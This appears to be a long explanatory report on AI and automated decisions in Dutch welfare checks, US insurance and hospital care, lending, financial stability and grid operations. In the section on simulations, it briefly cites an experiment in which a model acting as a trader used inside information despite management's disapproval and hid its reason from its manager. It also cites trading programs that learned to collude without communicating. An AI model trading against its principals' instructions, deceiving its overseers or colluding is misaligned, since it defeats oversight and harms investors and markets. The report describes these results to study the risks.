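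Such tests were not standard practice elsewhere. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, had looked into similar systems in five European countries. Its *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that Rotterdam had code to test whether its model singled out vulnerable groups but had never run it. France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

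Amsterdam's tests revealed bias in Smart Check, and the city revised the model and tried the new version on live applications. The Rainforest Journalism Fund, which describes the reporting on the project, says that some biases remained in this pilot, including one against women, and that the city scrapped the system. The developers had followed the recommended practices and spent heavily, but the fund reports that they still did not find Smart Check "fair and effective".

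A model that passes a test on old cases can still fail on new ones. Suppose a model relies partly on irregular income to flag applicants, and its developers adjust it until it flags men and women equally often among past applicants. If a larger share of the women who apply next year have irregular incomes, it will flag women more often, even though the model hasn't changed. The old cases may also be misleading, since they record only the errors that caseworkers found, and caseworkers find more errors among people they investigate more often.

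Like Joan's loan officer, Amsterdam's caseworkers could be biased. The Pulitzer Center reports that Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, saw the model as a chance to remove bias from the city's benefits system. To be worth having, a new model should find more of the applications that need investigation than caseworkers do, or wrongly flag fewer people, without shifting the burden onto another group.

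Amsterdam's model was unfair despite the city's safeguards, but they allowed the city to discover this during a pilot. The city also gave journalists several versions of the algorithm and data on how it had assessed real applicants. The tax authority evaluated its model's technical performance and financial yield for years, but did not properly examine whom the model was selecting until late 2019, after more than six years of use. When a member of parliament asked for the model, the Ministry of Finance replied that it could not hand over software as readable documents, and supplied more than seventy related papers instead.

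### What citizens can gain from automation

Automation made the Dutch system faster for most people. The authority checked every childcare application by computer and approved low-risk ones without further review, while people whose applications went to a reviewer could wait months. In 2024 the state paid out about €20.7 billion in benefits of all kinds, and at the start of 2026 the benefits service had the equivalent of 1,840 full-time staff, not counting those working on compensation. Even with help from the other public bodies that run the system, the service probably could not assess millions of monthly payments by hand without making many more people wait.

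Automation also treats parents with the same records alike, which is useful when the rule is good. Under an all-or-nothing rule, that consistency means a sympathetic official cannot overlook a shortfall of €80.

Automation could increase people's agency most where the state uses it to find those who are missing out on benefits. According to Accountancy Vanmorgen, an estimated 12 percent of Dutch people entitled to help with health insurance do not receive it, compared with 11 percent for housing benefit and 3 percent for childcare benefit. The state already holds much of the necessary information, so it could in principle identify many of these people and pay them, or at least send them a completed form. It is uncertain whether they would accept, because the government does not know how many of them don't apply for fear of having to pay the money back.

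That fear would be more reasonable if the state based automatic payments on an estimate of income and corrected the estimate a year later. The Dutch government is therefore looking into awards that are final from the start. It also intends to replace childcare benefit with direct funding for childcare providers, which would spare parents the annual settlement. Parliament is due to receive a reform agenda by the end of 2026, and politicians will still have to make the main choices after that.

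Language models could do different work from the scoring systems described so far, such as reading letters. At the Dutch tax authority, employees read post that the scanner cannot process and decide which department should get it. If a language model took over this job and sent a parent's letter to the wrong department, she could lose her benefit because the reviewer would think she had not replied. She would be safer if the authority gave her a receipt, kept the original letter and let staff redirect it. The authority could measure the error rate by having employees sort a random sample of a thousand letters and comparing their decisions with the model's.

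A language model could also write to parents to explain what was wrong with their applications, which many Dutch parents tried for years to find out. It would need access to the actual reason for the check. Without that, it could still write a clear, polite letter giving a plausible reason, and the parent might spend months gathering evidence to rebut a reason that had played no part in the decision.

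## Who decides about care when insurers and hospitals use AI?

In the United States, a doctor decides what treatment a patient needs, but an insurer often decides whether the patient gets it, because few people can pay for surgery or weeks of nursing care themselves. Insurers now use AI when they judge whether care is necessary, and hospitals use it to pick out patients who need attention.

Much of the evidence on insurers comes from Medicare, the federal programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. Under traditional Medicare, the government pays for care and rarely requires prior authorisation, which is approval of a treatment before the patient has it. Under Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide the benefits and often require it. In 2023 the private plans made nearly two prior authorisation decisions per member, while traditional Medicare made about one for every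 hundred people, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against insurers' practices.

### How nH Predict enters a coverage decision

nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility, where people recover after hospital with daily nursing or therapy. It belongs to naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. Patients and their families are suing both companies over it. The companies describe how their staff use the tool in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). That is one party's account, and no court has tested it.

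Ruth, an invented patient, is 84 and has broken her hip. The tool compares her with about six million earlier patients in a database and estimates that she will stay 17 days. It also estimates how much movement she will regain and how much therapy and help at home she will need, and it shows where similar patients went afterwards.

A care coordinator at naviHealth, usually a nurse or physical therapist, uses these estimates to plan Ruth's discharge and to help choose when to review whether she still needs to be in the facility. At the review, the coordinator collects records from the facility and can approve more days, but cannot refuse them. A coordinator who is unsure refers the case to a medical director, a physician who decides whether coverage continues. naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors. UnitedHealth Group maintains that the medical directors apply Medicare's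 criteria to each patient and never rely on nH Predict to refuse care.

If the medical director ends her coverage, Ruth receives a notice, but she gets a detailed explanation only if she appeals. She therefore has to decide whether to appeal without knowing exactly why her coverage is ending. In the meantime, she can go home or stay and risk having to pay for the bed.

Even on the company's account, the prediction has some influence, because it helps determine when somebody asks whether Ruth should leave. If she will be ready on day 24, a review on day 15 could end her coverage nine days too early, while a review on day 22 could end it only two days too early. The coordinator can pick another date, and an early review may well end in approval. Ruth may also benefit from the estimate, since it gives her family two weeks' warning to install a ramp and arrange a carer.

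The coordinator's freedom depends on what her managers reward. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the predicted days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. One percent of a 17-day stay is about four hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, a coordinator could give Ruth an extra week, but would have to make up for it by shortening other patients' stays.

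### What the families allege and what the court has decided

The first named plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family disagreed that he was ready to stop and paid for further care for nearly a year, until he died.

The complaint, filed in November 2023, alleges that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to override doctors with "rigid and unrealistic predictions for recovery", according to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare hit with class action over alleged use of AI*. It also alleges that the tool has a 90 percent error rate and that the company kept using it because so few patients appeal.

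No court has yet found any of this to be true. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the families argue that UnitedHealthcare broke its contract, which promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The case could therefore establish who decided on Lokken's care without establishing whether the decision was medically right.

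The families have since won access to a good deal of evidence. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its developers meant it to replace physicians' judgment, and what savings the company expected when it bought naviHealth. UnitedHealth must also disclose how it evaluated and paid its coordinators. It can withhold the tool's data, rules and source code, so outsiders still won't be able to test the predictions. The order does not decide whether the tool makes coverage decisions.

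The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That fits the families' account, but the insurer brought in the contractor and the tool together, so the contractor's staff and targets might have raised the denial rate even without the tool's predictions.

Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 and gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of other patients. Those dates may slip, because at a hearing on 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) told both sides to propose new deadlines. It also allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which generally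 blocks lawsuits over prices that a regulator has already accepted. The families want back part of their premiums, and *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that the policies were worth less than members paid for them.

### Why 90 percent of appeals is not 90 percent of denials

The alleged error rate comes from appeals. According to the complaint, patients who appealed got their denials overturned about 90 percent of the time, but only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with the other 9,980 denials left unexamined.

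Better figures exist for the step before Ruth's, when a patient asks to enter a nursing facility. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026), a report by the federal health department's inspector general, covers 19 insurers in June 2024. They denied 12 percent of requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18 percent of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95 percent of the appealed denials.

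Out of 1,000 denials, about 180 were appealed and 171 were overturned. If every reversal corrected a mistake, the appeals alone show only that the error rate was somewhere between 17 percent, if none of the unappealed denials was wrong, and 99 percent, if all of them were.

Patients who appeal a denial probably have stronger cases than those who don't, since doctors are more likely to help when a denial looks clearly wrong. The reversal rate on appeal would then overstate how many of the other denials were wrong. But some people with strong cases are too ill or confused to appeal. A reversal may not prove an error either, because the doctor may have sent in a document that the first reviewer never saw. Independent physicians could determine how often denials are wrong by reviewing a random sample of all denials, including those nobody appealed.

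The figures are also weak evidence about nH Predict. naviHealth handled half the requests in the inspector general's review and denied 14 percent of them. Of the denials that were appealed, 97 percent were reversed. But UnitedHealth Group says its coordinators stopped using the tool for prior authorisation in May 2023, a year before the month under review. If so, naviHealth's staff denied these requests without it.

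Even so, HHS OIG concludes that some patients were initially refused care they needed, and it found that insurers' denial rates ranged from 0.4 to 23 percent. Some insurers may have had sicker members than others, but a gap that wide suggests that Ruth's chances of approval depend partly on which company insures her. Across all kinds of care in Medicare Advantage, patients appealed 11.5 percent of denials in 2024 and won at least partly in 80.7 percent of those appeals, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*.

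### WISeR brings prior authorisation to traditional Medicare

Mary Langley, a retired 70-year-old in Oklahoma, paid more for traditional Medicare because she did not want to be "at the mercy of private insurance companies". In January 2026 the government began requiring approval from private reviewers for some treatments under traditional Medicare too, and Langley decided to have her shoulder replaced sooner than she had planned (HPPR, *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews*, 2026).

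The new programme is the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, is testing it for six years in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 kinds of treatment, including steroid injections in the spine, implants that stimulate nerves, some knee surgery for arthritis, and skin substitutes for wounds. It exempts emergency treatments, inpatient-only treatments, and treatments where delay would pose a substantial risk.

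CMS had reasons to review some of these treatments more closely. According to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*, the average cost of a skin substitute rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. Skin substitutes made up 83 percent of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent on the treatments WISeR covers. A review that stops a clinic from billing for worthless skin substitutes saves public money and spares patients the procedure.

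Each state has one technology company that reviews the requests, such as Humata Health in Oklahoma and Cohere Health in Texas. A doctor sends the patient's records, and the company's software checks them against Medicare's existing coverage rules. The software's check can lead to an approval, but only a licensed clinician can recommend that Medicare refuse to pay. Critics doubt that requiring a clinician is enough, because busy clinicians often defer to software. A doctor can skip prior authorisation, but then the same company reviews the claim after treatment and before payment, so the doctor or patient risks having to cover the cost.

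The companies receive a share of the savings from care that their reviews prevent. If the share were, hypothetically, 10 percent, a company would earn $200 when a patient goes without a $2,000 procedure and nothing when she has it. CMS also penalises companies for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates, which should discourage reckless refusals. But the appeal-rate penalty depends on patients and doctors appealing, and KFF found that they contested only 6.4 percent of denials in traditional Medicare in 2022. Paying a fixed fee per review and auditing a random sample of refusals would remove the financial incentive to refuse care while keeping the reviews.

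The early months went badly for many patients. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer, spent ten hours traveling for one injection because his clinic learned only during his first visit that he needed approval (CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*). In Texas, officials estimated that the reviewers approved 62 percent of requests on the first try, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. CMS demanded information or an improvement plan from at least four of the six companies within three months, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. The article draws on records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained by suing the agency.

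WISeR has reduced the use of the treatments it covers. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. From January to June 2026, spinal injections in the pilot states fell by 15.0 percent and the other treatments by 19.5 percent relative to other states, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Neprash says they can't yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary".

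The study measures the effect of the whole requirement to ask permission, of which AI is only one part. Some doctors may have stopped proposing injections because the paperwork took too long, which would also have happened with human reviewers. To isolate the effect of the software, CMS could randomly assign requests to reviewers with and without it, compare their decisions, and check on the patients some months later.

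Citizens have had little say in this. Fu reports in *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, determined in May that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before starting it. That would have given legislators a chance to stop it. CMS may extend the programme to more treatments and states if it judges the test a success, so whoever defines success will influence whether it expands. If savings were the only measure, refusing care that patients need would count as much as refusing care they don't need.

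### The hospital's records supplier as a source of AI

Hospitals use software to predict which patients will deteriorate, return after discharge or miss an appointment. These predictions mostly influence whom doctors and nurses see first, and seldom lead to anyone being refused treatment.

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65 percent used predictive models, and 79 percent of those used models from the company that supplies their electronic health records. Among hospitals with models, 61 percent had tested them for accuracy on their own patients, and 44 percent had tested them for bias. Hospitals with healthier finances were more likely to run these tests, so patients at poorer hospitals were more likely to depend on a model that their hospital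 had not tested.

The supplier has a large advantage over rivals because its model already has access to the patients' data and can show alerts on the screen where nurses work. The supplier also chooses which predictions to offer. If it offers a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but none for delirium, a hospital with one emergency team will probably send it to more patients with suspected sepsis, even if no doctor or manager decided that sepsis mattered more.

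A hospital can find out how often an AI model errs by testing it on its own patients. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports such a test at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model came from Epic, the largest supplier of hospital records in the country. Per 1,000 hospital stays, it would have flagged about 180, of which about 22 involved sepsis, and missed about 44 other sepsis cases. Epic has since released a new version, to which these numbers do not apply. But a hospital that relied on the old version without checking it would for years have sent nurses mostly to patients without sepsis.

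A hospital can keep this influence by first running a model silently for a few months and comparing its alerts with what happened to the patients. It can then decide whether to switch the model on and at what threshold. Small hospitals often lack the analysts to do this, but they could share analysts much as they share laboratories.

### When cost stood in for illness

A model can predict its target accurately and still lead to help going to the wrong people. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found this in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They studied a model that a large hospital used to help choose patients for a programme that gave people with complex needs extra nursing and easier appointments. The model ranked patients by the predicted cost of their care in the following year, on the assumption that sicker people cost more.

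Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had more trouble getting care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. Near the top of the ranking, where the hospital enrolled people automatically, Black patients had about 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients with equal scores. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this gap would have raised the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

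The model did not use race, and it predicted spending about equally well for both groups. Somebody had to decide that the programme should target future illness instead of future bills. When the researchers and the seller developed a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, the bias fell by 84 percent. The *Washington Post* identified the seller as Optum, which, like naviHealth, belongs to UnitedHealth.

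The study became a standard warning in medicine, but in the 2023 survey, four years after the study appeared, more than half of the hospitals with predictive models did not report testing them for bias locally. A 2024 rule from the federal health department gave hospitals and insurers that take federal money until May 2025 to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by the tools they use in patient care.

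### A trial in which AI helped

Sweden has tested a use of AI in breast screening that benefited patients without taking a choice away from them. Screening there normally requires two radiologists to read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, Kristina Lång of Lund University and her colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening or screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or lower, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas to help the radiologists.

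Radiologists working with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and did 44 percent fewer readings. False alarms were about as common in both groups. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm, so the researchers also counted the cancers that came to light between screenings. In the final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, there were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial gave good evidence that women were no worse off with far fewer readings. The trial tested one product in one country, and did not show whether AI saved lives or whether radiologists would stay as skilled after years of relying on it.

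The software in MASAI influenced care because its score determined whether a second radiologist read a woman's images. But if her score was low, one radiologist still looked at her images and could call her back, and nobody earned more because she went without a second reading. The hours saved could also help other patients if health services use them to shorten waits for scans. If a clinic cut radiologists' posts instead, it would keep the savings and its patients would wait as long as before.

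## How does AI in finance affect access to credit and control of markets?

Banks and insurers use AI to assess individuals, so it influences whether Joan, the self-employed plumber, gets a loan and how much she pays for it. Banks and investment funds also depend on many of the same models and suppliers, so a single error or outage can affect many of them at once. A bank's use of AI might therefore get Joan a cheaper loan while making the bank's systems more likely to fail at the same time as its rivals' systems.

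### How a score becomes a loan

When Joan asks to borrow $15,000, the bank's model uses her past debts, her income and the payments through her account to estimate how likely she is to default (fail to repay). Many lenders convert this estimate into a score, but a percentage is easier to follow. Suppose the model estimates a 6 percent chance that she will default within the year.

The bank then works out what that risk costs. If it usually loses 60 percent of a loan when a borrower defaults, its expected loss on Joan is 0.06 × 0.60 × $15,000, or $540, which is 3.6 percent of the loan. It might add 5 percent for its own costs and 2 percent for profit, and offer her an interest rate of 10.6 percent. Her rate would be 8.8 percent if her chance of default were 3 percent, and 14.2 percent if it were 12 percent.

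The bank can also respond to the risk by lending less. If it accepts an expected loss of at most $300 per customer, it will lend Joan about $8,300, which may not be enough for a van. Or it can refuse everyone whose risk is above 5 percent, in which case she gets nothing. The same estimate can lead to any of these three outcomes, so the bank's managers have a lot of influence even when they buy the model from someone else. They have less if they follow the score mechanically. For that reason, the EU's highest court ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision.

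A different model might raise Joan's interest rate for reasons unrelated to risk. Suppose the bank uses it to predict which customers will accept the first offer they see. If Joan seems too busy to compare lenders, the bank could charge her 12 percent, and she would have no way to tell that 1.4 percentage points of that rate had nothing to do with her chance of default.

Insurers use predictions in a similar way, but better predictions can also undo the sharing of risk that makes insurance affordable. Imagine 100 households, of which 90 will each claim an average of $800 a year and 10 will each claim an average of $2,800. An insurer that cannot tell them apart must charge everyone about $1,000, before its own costs. If a model lets the insurer tell them apart, it can charge the 90 households $200 less and the other 10 households $1,800 more. Rival insurers would have to do the same or lose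 their cheapest customers and keep the expensive ones. The 10 households may then be unable to afford insurance from any company, even if every insurer built its own model.

### Who gains from better predictions?

A more accurate lending model should help borrowers whose risk the old model overestimated and hurt those whose risk it underestimated. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) examines who these borrowers are. It uses data on about nine million American mortgages issued between 2009 and 2013 to compare two ways of predicting which borrowers would fall at least three months behind on their payments within three years. One is logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and the other is a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. The main versions of both models excluded race.

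The random forest predicted defaults more accurately. It lowered the estimated default risk for roughly 65 percent of white and Asian borrowers but only about half of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

Fuster and colleagues found that most of the difference came from the random forest's flexibility in combining facts. For example, a small deposit might be harmless when a borrower has a high income but a warning sign when she has a low one, and a less flexible model can miss that. Inferring race from other information in the application played a small part, so removing the details that reveal a borrower's race would leave most of the difference in place.

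Fuster and colleagues also simulated a market in which lenders competed using each model. With the random forest, slightly more people got a mortgage and the gap in approval rates between racial groups narrowed a little. But the gap in interest rates widened, and rates varied more within each group. Families whom lenders would otherwise have refused gain the option of a mortgage if they can afford the rate, but families who would have qualified anyway may pay more.

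The approvals and prices came from a simulation, so real lenders might use the same predictions differently. The data also covered only people who had received a mortgage. A model trained on past loans has little information about people whom banks have always refused, and those people have the most to gain or lose from a change in who gets credit.

### How widely do banks and funds use AI?

In a speech on 1 October 2026, *Where AI risks meet*, European Central Bank (ECB) president Christine Lagarde said that nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks use generative AI, which produces text, images or code, The Brussels Times reports. But she also cited a survey this year in which only 5 percent of asset managers said they gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades.

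The only AI at a bank in the larger group might be a chatbot that its lawyers use to summarise contracts. Even the 5 percent includes firms whose AI only recommends trades, which a person may be free to reject. But the figure is a share of managers, not of the money they invest, so it could understate the influence of a few very large firms. Lagarde thinks the share could grow.

In November the ECB published a longer analysis, Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026), which draws on surveys, evidence from banks and investment funds, and recent research. About 20 percent of EU businesses used at least one AI technology in 2025, about 6.5 percentage points more than the year before, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). In American surveys, AI adoption was higher in finance than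 in manufacturing. According to the ECB paper, such surveys should not be compared directly, because they ask different groups different questions. Comparing the 20 percent with Lagarde's nine in ten would exaggerate banks' lead, because her figure covers only significant banks.

The paper also cites data from the AI company Anthropic on how people use its chatbot, Claude. The share of task-related conversations in which users handed the task to Claude instead of working through it together rose from 27 percent in January 2025 to 39 percent in August. These users work in many fields, so the figure is only weak evidence of what banks might do.

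Banks and asset managers increasingly use AI to score borrowers, detect fraud and manage portfolios. The ECB paper finds that they can share a risk even when they use AI for different tasks. For example, if a bank and an insurer rent the same model, a faulty update could lead the bank to refuse good borrowers and the insurer to accuse honest customers of fraud.

A bank can be exposed to AI even if it uses none. For example, a translation agency that loses its customers to AI may be unable to repay its loan. The bank may also have lent to businesses that cannot operate without the same few model and cloud suppliers. The paper calls for better data on these risks, since a bank may know its own suppliers but not its borrowers'.

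### How one signal could make everyone sell

Shared models could also affect the price of an investment. Suppose ten funds each hold $100 million of a supermarket chain's bonds, which are loans that investors can trade. All ten rent the same model, which estimates the chance of default from company reports. Each fund sets its software to sell a fifth of its holding if the estimate rises above 5 percent, and another fifth if it rises above 8 percent.

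1. The chain publishes a report with an ambiguous sentence about its debts. The model misreads it and raises its estimate from 3 to 6 percent for all ten funds.
2. Within a minute, each fund tries to sell $20 million of bonds. Together they are selling $200 million in a market where buyers normally take about $50 million a day.
3. The price falls by 10 percent. The model treats the fall as further bad news and raises its estimate to 9 percent, so the funds try to sell another fifth.
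4. Some funds bought their bonds with borrowed money. Their lenders now demand repayment, because the bonds securing the loans are worth less. These funds have to sell even if their managers have read the report and think it harmless.
5. Banks see the lower bond price and charge the chain more for its next loan. The chain is now in worse financial shape because of a misreading.

If the funds had used ten different models, perhaps three would have misread the sentence. Those three funds would have tried to sell $60 million of bonds in total, and some of the other seven might have bought at the lower price. Because the funds share one model, the developer's choices about how to interpret a report influence the price more than any one fund manager does, although each manager may believe that her fund has reached its own view.

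A shared model is not enough to cause this. The funds must also own similar assets, set similar rules and be large compared with the buyers. If they give the model different instructions, they may trade differently. And if the chain really is about to fail, fast selling makes the price reflect that sooner, which protects people who would otherwise have overpaid for the bonds.

The ESRB (2025), the EU's watchdog for risks to the whole financial system, traces such risks to five sources, three of which appear in this example. The funds have common exposures because they own the same bonds, and some have leverage because they borrowed to buy them. The firms are also interconnected, so the lenders' demands spread the trouble. The fourth source, a liquidity mismatch, would arise if the funds had promised their own investors immediate withdrawals, since they could not sell the bonds that fast at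 a normal price. The fifth, a lack of substitutes, would matter if the model's supplier failed and the funds had no other way to assess bonds.

The ESRB ranks difficulty of monitoring above concentration among suppliers as a feature of AI that can make these problems worse. A regulator who inspected the ten funds one at a time could find each within its own limits and miss that the same sentence would prompt all of them to sell.

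The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, raised similar worries in a 2024 report that named dependence on a few suppliers and correlated markets among the main vulnerabilities. BIS's *Financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2025), a summary of that report, explains that financial firms adopt AI partly to cut costs and partly to stay competitive. The same pressures could lead a fund manager to rent the model her rivals use, even if she understood the risk of relying on the same one.

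In *The rise of artificial intelligence*, Leitner, Singh and colleagues (2024) made the ECB's warning conditional on the financial system using AI widely and on AI suppliers being concentrated. Lagarde's figures suggest that large banks now use generative AI widely enough to meet the first condition, but asset managers are still a long way from widely using AI to trade with little supervision.

### What have simulations and real crashes shown?

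Much of the direct evidence on how AI traders behave together comes from simulations, and the results vary with the type of AI. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compared Q-learning programs, which make a choice many times and gradually favour whatever has given the best results, with large language models. The Q-learning programs coordinated well but were prone to something like a bank run, in which each investor does better by withdrawing money if others are withdrawing theirs. The large language models were less prone to runs, but their behaviour was varied and hard to predict. Varied behaviour can protect a market from everyone selling at once, but it also makes it harder for regulators to predict what will happen in a crisis.

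Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, had language models repeat classic experiments on herding, in which each trader gets a private hint about what an asset is worth and can see how earlier traders acted. The models relied more on their own hints than people had, and so followed the crowd less. This is good evidence against the idea that AI must increase herding. But Hansen and Lee could get the models to herd by explicitly telling them to maximise profit. Relying on private hints also would not stop the ten funds in the supermarket example from selling together, because they all get their hint from one supplier.

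Lagarde cited two further experiments, which concern misconduct more than herding. In one, described in ECO's *Lagarde quer cooperação global para travar riscos da inteligência artificial* (2026), a model acted as a trader at a fictional investment firm. It traded on inside information despite management's disapproval and hid the reason for the trade from its manager. In the other, trading programs in a simulated market learned to collude without communicating. If that happened in a real market, investors could pay distorted prices without there being any price-fixing agreement for a regulator to find.

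Automated selling has spread through real markets, but the best-known cases involved older and simpler software. In August 2007, several American funds that picked shares with statistical models lost large sums within days. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo concluded that at least one big fund had probably sold quickly to raise cash, which moved prices against other funds with similar holdings. The funds had ended up with similar holdings without needing a common supplier, because they had independently found similar strategies that worked.

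On 6 May 2010, in the flash crash, one firm used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures, contracts whose value follows the stock market. According to American regulators, the program set its selling pace by the volume of trading, regardless of price. Other programs began rapidly trading the contracts with one another, which increased the volume and made the first program sell faster. American share indexes fell by a further 5 to 6 percent in minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. The futures began to recover after the exchange's system paused trading in them for five seconds.

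These crashes are good evidence that similar holdings and badly chosen rules can lead many traders to sell when one does, but they don't show how often today's AI models would cause the same thing. The 2010 crash also suggests that an exchange can limit the damage by pausing trading long enough for buyers to return, even if it doesn't know how each trader's software works.

### How much trouble do shared suppliers already cause?

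Banks' dependence on outside technology companies is easier to observe. The ECB's November 2026 *Financial Stability Review* warns of "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers". Its chapter *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Wendelborn, 2026) examines the causes of major cyber incidents that euro area banks reported between January 2025 and September 2026. About one in five began at an outside supplier, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026).

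Press reports differ on this number. CNA (2026) also gives one-fifth, while Income Magazine's *BCE*, a Romanian article relaying a Reuters report, gives one-third. The ECB's figure is almost certainly one-fifth. CeFPro Connect reports that a separate review by the EU's three financial supervisory authorities put the share at nearly one-third, but that review covered insurers and investment firms as well as banks.

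Neither number measures AI failures. The supervisors' review counted disruptions as varied as the blackout in Spain and Portugal and an outage of TARGET, the system European banks use to settle payments. The ECB found that malicious acts caused a relatively small share of the major incidents at banks, that most incidents had a limited impact, and that none has yet threatened the euro area's banking system as a whole.

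The figures also count every incident equally, as Trading Center's *Banche dell'eurozona, circa un incidente informatico grave su cinque* (2026) points out. A one-hour outage at a supplier with fifty client banks may lock out more people than a week-long failure at a small bank. The article gives the hypothetical example of two banks that buy their customer login from the same company. If the login fails, customers of both banks lose access to their money, even though the banks' own records are intact. The banks might have a replacement supplier in mind, but that supplier would have to handle all of them switching on the same morning.

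The European Banking Authority, which sets common rules for banks in the EU, likewise warns that problems at a shared supplier could spread to several banks. Cyprus Mail's *Banks face growing cyber risks as AI and financial links raise concerns* (2026) reports that the authority expects AI to increase dependence on outside suppliers and exposure to cyberattacks and fraud. Banks also use AI, including the most advanced models, to find weaknesses in their own systems. But attackers may benefit more for now, because a bank has to test a repair before installing it in an essential service, while an attacker can exploit a flaw as soon as he finds it. The ESRB expects this advantage to last for the short to medium term.

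### Can AI help smaller lenders and banks?

A shared supplier can make a small bank more secure. The ECB notes that large technology companies often get privileged access to AI models that are good at finding security flaws, and have the experts to use them on their clients' behalf. A savings bank with four security staff could hardly match that alone, so leaving the supplier might make its customers less safe.

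Renting AI models could also help with lending. Suppose Joan's town has one bank and a credit union that has never offered business loans because it cannot afford a team of analysts. If the credit union can rent a credit model for $20,000 a year, Joan has a second place to apply. This helps her as long as the credit union does not refuse everyone the bank refuses. The benefit is plausible but not well established, and the ESRB sees barriers to entry among AI suppliers as a separate risk. More lenders might compete for Joan's business while fewer companies supply the models they all use.

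Cheap access also leaves small lenders exposed if the supplier changes its terms or has to withdraw the model, as happened to European users of two advanced American models in June 2026. Lagarde wants Europe to become an indispensable part of the AI supply chain, so that its access to the tools that protect its financial system does not depend on decisions made elsewhere. Similarly, if a credit union lost a rented model that was its only means of assessing business loans, it might have to stop lending to people like Joan until it found another model or trained someone to read the applications.

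## Who controls essential services when their AI fails or is withdrawn?

A credit union that loses its lending model can stop making loans for a few weeks, but an electricity company has to keep supplying power while it looks for new software, because hospitals, water pumps and traffic lights need electricity all the time. Who can keep a service running depends on what the AI was doing and who had the power to withdraw it.

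### Advice and direct control on a power grid

AI can advise the people in a grid's control room or control the equipment directly. In July 2025 California's main grid operator, the California Independent System Operator, announced a pilot of OATI's advisory software, Genie. The operator receives hundreds of reports about lines and transformers that are out of service or soon will be. Its engineers had been searching these reports for keywords and entering them into a program that calculates the effect on the power supply. Genie uses generative AI to read the reports for them.

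If Genie misreads a report, an engineer may notice before the mistake affects anyone. If Genie stops working, the engineers can go back to reading the reports themselves. Genie still has some influence, because it filters what the engineers see.

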